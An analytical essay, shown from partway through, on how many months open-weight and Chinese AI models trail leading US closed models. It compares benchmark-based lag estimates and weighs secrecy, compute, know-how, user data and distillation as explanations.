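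| Contract terms | Permission to train rival models | Everything a customer sees | no single match |
| Account bans and regional blocks | Access for Chinese companies | Whatever false accounts and resellers still obtained | no single match, though Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is a month or two late |

OpenAI hid more about o1 than about GPT-4, yet rivals matched o1 in less than half the time. This doesn't show that hiding more is useless, because DeepSeek already had a strong base model to build on, whereas GPT-4's followers had to pretrain one. The three cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of any one measure. Data series that track many models over several years are better evidence.

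### Measuring a lag

Most of these series compare open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese labs have built most of the best open-weight models since early 2025, so the series also show roughly how far China trails the United States. Before that, Meta often had the best open-weight model. This is probably why Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but put the average lag for open-weight models at only three months.

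*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's parameters became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Flagship models were thus roughly two to six months behind at launch. After launch, a model's lag grows by a day every day, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days by 3 December 2026.

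This kind of lag measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, and it can be much shorter than the time a particular lead lasted. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first closed model to score as high. But Llama 3.1 405B was also the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on MMLU, which had taken 16 months. A lab that wants to know how long its newest model will stay ahead needs to know how long that particular lead will last, which nobody can measure until a follower catches up.

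Epoch AI averaged the lag over days instead of launches, using its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open-weight models, because Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher best-estimate score would raise the average to six months.

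A lag can also be calculated from a difference in ability, if the leader improves at a steady rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the longest tasks that models can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. If the closed models' task length doubles every *D* months and is *r* times as long as the open models', the lag is

*D* log₂ *r*

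months. Mozilla estimated *D* at 5.5 and *r* at 1.74, which gives 4.4 months. It also estimated that the open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is a lot to extrapolate from a simple fit.

### Why the series disagree

The measured lead depends most on the choice of tests. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each of a series of score thresholds, usually set five percentage points apart. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

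This is probably because developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or by letting its questions into their training data. But private tests can underrate open models. To keep the questions secret, testers often run these models on outside companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower the score.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found an even larger difference for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on the tests that CAISI chose. It scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on an unpublished programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

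Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. On Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on preliminary results. Raschka's figure of 95 days, or about 3.1 months, falls between these two ranges.

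K3 was further behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, the best models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. For GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. It also lists open models as about 7 months behind on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

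A company choosing a coding assistant and a government worried about cyberattacks could therefore reasonably use different lags for the same model. The private tests are more informative for judging secrecy.

### Leads that begin before release

All these series measure a lab's lead from the day a closed model becomes public, but the lead begins earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts 218 days between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model.

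Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. scaling01 estimates that it would score 161 on Epoch's index, about the same as Claude Fable 5 (160), which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by the time Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. That was 148 days after Fable 5's release and 253 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. The 64-day lag at launch was less than half as long as either period.

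The comparison is a little unfair to Moonshot, whose own staff must have had Kimi K3.1 Pro before the public did. A fair comparison would count only the extra time American labs hold their models back. scaling01 guessed that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month. Restricting a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can add much more.

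### Whether lags grew as labs withheld more

Labs kept tightening their measures between September 2024, when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, and 2026, when Anthropic imposed large-scale bans. If these measures slowed rivals substantially, leads should have grown longer over the same period.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and that it had since widened on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models also rose, from three months to four. OpenAI had been hiding o1's reasoning traces for four months when the gap was smallest, so hiding them wasn't enough to stop rivals from catching up. The later widening fits better with Google's and Anthropic's switch to showing summaries of traces in May 2025, but it also coincides with the leading labs' heavy spending on chips.

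By other measures, leads shortened. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking for the best open-weight models of mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. CAISI's overall estimate fell too. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in April, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The shortest of the five lags at release that Raschka listed was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, when American defences against copying were at their strongest.

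Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. They reported that this time has halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, because the original R1 fell short on this broader set of tests and only DeepSeek's May 2025 update matched it. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Six months is well over half of 8.5, so the halving is only approximate, and three eras are a very small sample. Still, the shrinking delay is hard to reconcile with secrecy that works better every year.

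Timing explains some of the disagreement. Epoch's 2026 average only runs to May, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. New restrictions are also slow to affect the lag, because a model released in November may have been trained on outputs its developer collected in spring. If the autumn 2026 crackdown is working, most of the effect will show up in 2027. Z.AI's delay may be an early sign.

The measures could still have added a month or two to the lag, since differences between tests would hide an effect that small. A six-month effect should have shown up in all of these series.

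### Lags among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

These three companies can all afford huge numbers of chips, and each hides its methods and raw reasoning traces from the others. The lags among them give some idea of how long a lead lasts when computing power is not the main obstacle. The table shows the number of days until each company first released a model with at least the same score, based on the scores and release dates Epoch published in May 2026.

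| Level first reached by | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (score 150.00) | – | 103 days | 182 days | 256 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (153.45) | 23 days | – | 79 days | more than 191 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 (155.89) | – | 14 days | 70 days | more than 112 days |

Epoch's scores have margins of error of several points, so these counts are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.11 points of GPT-5 after 109 days, which most people would call a match.

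GPT-4's lead over Google and Anthropic lasted 11 or 12 months. By 2025 and 2026, leads among the three companies had shrunk to between two weeks and six months, although all three were hiding more than before. Some of these leads were too short for the follower to have learned anything from the leader. For example, OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out. The companies were working on similar ideas at the same time, and the lag mostly reflects which company launched first.

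Labs also release models more often now, which shortens measured lags even if research moves no faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the latest. If a lab releases models at regular intervals and may finish an improvement at any point between releases, the public sees the improvement half an interval later on average. That delay is about 107 days with 213-day intervals and about 26 days with 51-day intervals. This alone could account for up to 80 days of the apparent acceleration.

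GPT-5 offers the clearest comparison with an open-weight lab. Google, Anthropic and Moonshot all lacked OpenAI's recipe and its raw reasoning traces. Google matched GPT-5's score after 103 days and Moonshot after 256. OpenAI's secrecy can't have delayed Google by more than 103 days, and probably delayed it by far less, since Google must have been building Gemini 3 Pro already. Most of Moonshot's additional five months must have another cause, unless secrecy slows Chinese labs much more than American ones.

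It might hurt them more. Researchers move between American labs and take what they know with them, so OpenAI's methods may reach Google months before they reach labs in Beijing. American labs also use one another's products, and at least one of them, xAI, has trained on OpenAI's outputs. The three companies are therefore only a partial control.

Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon owns some of the largest data centres in the world, yet its model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have started late or given the project a small share of its chips.

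### Why followers stay behind

Computing power is probably the best explanation of why the lag has persisted. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A lab with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, which use most of the compute at AI labs. Even if a follower learned all of a leader's methods on launch day, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Epoch guesses that the difference in compute has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the difference in capability has too.

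On this account, though, one might have expected ten times the compute to produce a growing lead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that it was surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead. Followers must be getting something that partly makes up for their lack of chips.

One possible reason rivals catch up quickly is that a published result shows them it can be done. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one person had run it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information about how it worked. Several labs followed o1 within months without access to its method or its reasoning traces. Knowing that something works may therefore be most of what a capable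 lab needs to reproduce it.

But every lab learns on the same day that a result is possible, so this knowledge can't explain why Moonshot was 64 days behind and Amazon 175. It matters most for surprises such as o1. It matters less for improvements in programming, which by 2026 everyone already expected from the next model.

Unpublished know-how better explains the differences between followers. The best evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch. If they could work out the leaders' methods from public information, they would need fewer experiments. In the simple model of the lag, their search time *s* is still long. Know-how would also explain the cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which leads open up when a new kind of model appears and close as rivals work out the method.

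The weakness of this argument is that even a lab with good information has to run experiments, because a method that works in one company's model may need adjusting for another's. Much of the know-how may also be impossible to write down. In that case, a lab would keep most of its advantage even if it published its papers, and secrecy would explain little of its lead.

User data may become more important. Lambert expects closed labs to benefit from watching people use tools such as Claude Code for real work, because they can turn what they see into training tasks. K3's weakness on professional work fits this view. It was close to the best closed models on several coding tests, but Mozilla reported that Fable 5 beat it by 92 points on a chess-style rating of professional work graded by experts, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

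Training towards benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Lambert thinks Chinese labs do this slightly more than American ones because good scores help them raise money and attract users. The gap widened on both private and public tests after January 2025, so a change in this practice can't explain the whole trend.

### The dispute over distillation

Followers might also be making up for their lack of chips by training on the leaders' outputs. In the Reuters article of 17 November 2026 that AsiaOne carried, the US official called this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while the two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each answer suits the side that gave it, because the US government wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

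The official's best evidence is how efficient distillation is. Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation could let a lab reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and Epoch estimated that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to a lab short of chips because an American model answers a difficult question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer repeatedly.

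Anthropic holds a view close to the official's, though it also blames loopholes in chip controls.

Lambert disagreed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He accepted that MiniMax and Moonshot had taken enough text from Claude to improve their models meaningfully, but doubted that the text was crucial or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another lab's answers, and generating those attempts uses most of the compute.

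In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other companies' models, also credits reinforcement learning with the real leaps in capability.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert wrote that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thought Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 appeared a week after Fable 5, and K3 five weeks after. Both could have been trained on outputs from earlier Claude models, but the timing makes it unlikely that K3 came close to Fable 5 by copying it.

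This evidence supports the view that distillation is one factor among several. The official's claim also depends on the gap having narrowed, which only some series show since 2025. Still, the official could be right about particular labs. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicted that losing access to American outputs would be a temporary setback for labs that rely on them, and worst for independent labs, because large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

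Outputs and computing power are also partly interchangeable. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since a lab that can't buy chips can buy outputs produced on someone else's. Which of the two matters more may therefore depend on what else a lab has. A lab with plenty of chips could replace lost outputs by generating its own training data, but a lab that loses both has fewer ways to adapt.

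### Evidence that could settle the question

The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad may help to separate the effect of computing power from the effect of copying rivals' outputs. The rule should slow labs that rent chips abroad, such as Moonshot, much more than labs with their own data centres in China. Better defences against copying should slow both groups, and both should speed up again if they find another good source of outputs to copy.

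Comparing subjects could help too. Anthropic blocks many questions about hacking but answers questions about mathematics, so if outputs are important, the lag should grow faster in hacking than in mathematics. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that reliance on distillation might explain K3's poor results in hacking, but the leading American models had just made an unusually large jump there, and any follower would have looked bad for a while. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months in July and Epoch's estimate of 6 to 7 in October come from different tests, so they can't show whether the lag is growing. To find out, someone would have to run the same private tests on each new model.

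The effect of user data will be harder to separate from other factors. According to Mozilla, eight of the top ten models by text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight in August 2026. If their developers could learn from all that use, their lag on practical work should shrink. But anyone can run an open-weight model on their own servers, so the developers may never see much of how their models are used.

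The clearest evidence that secrecy itself prolongs a lead would be a case where a leading lab published the full recipe for a model and rivals without its chips then caught up much faster than usual. DeepSeek published most of R1's method, but R1 matched a result that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Since GPT-3, no leading lab has published a comparable account of a model that was still ahead of everyone else's.
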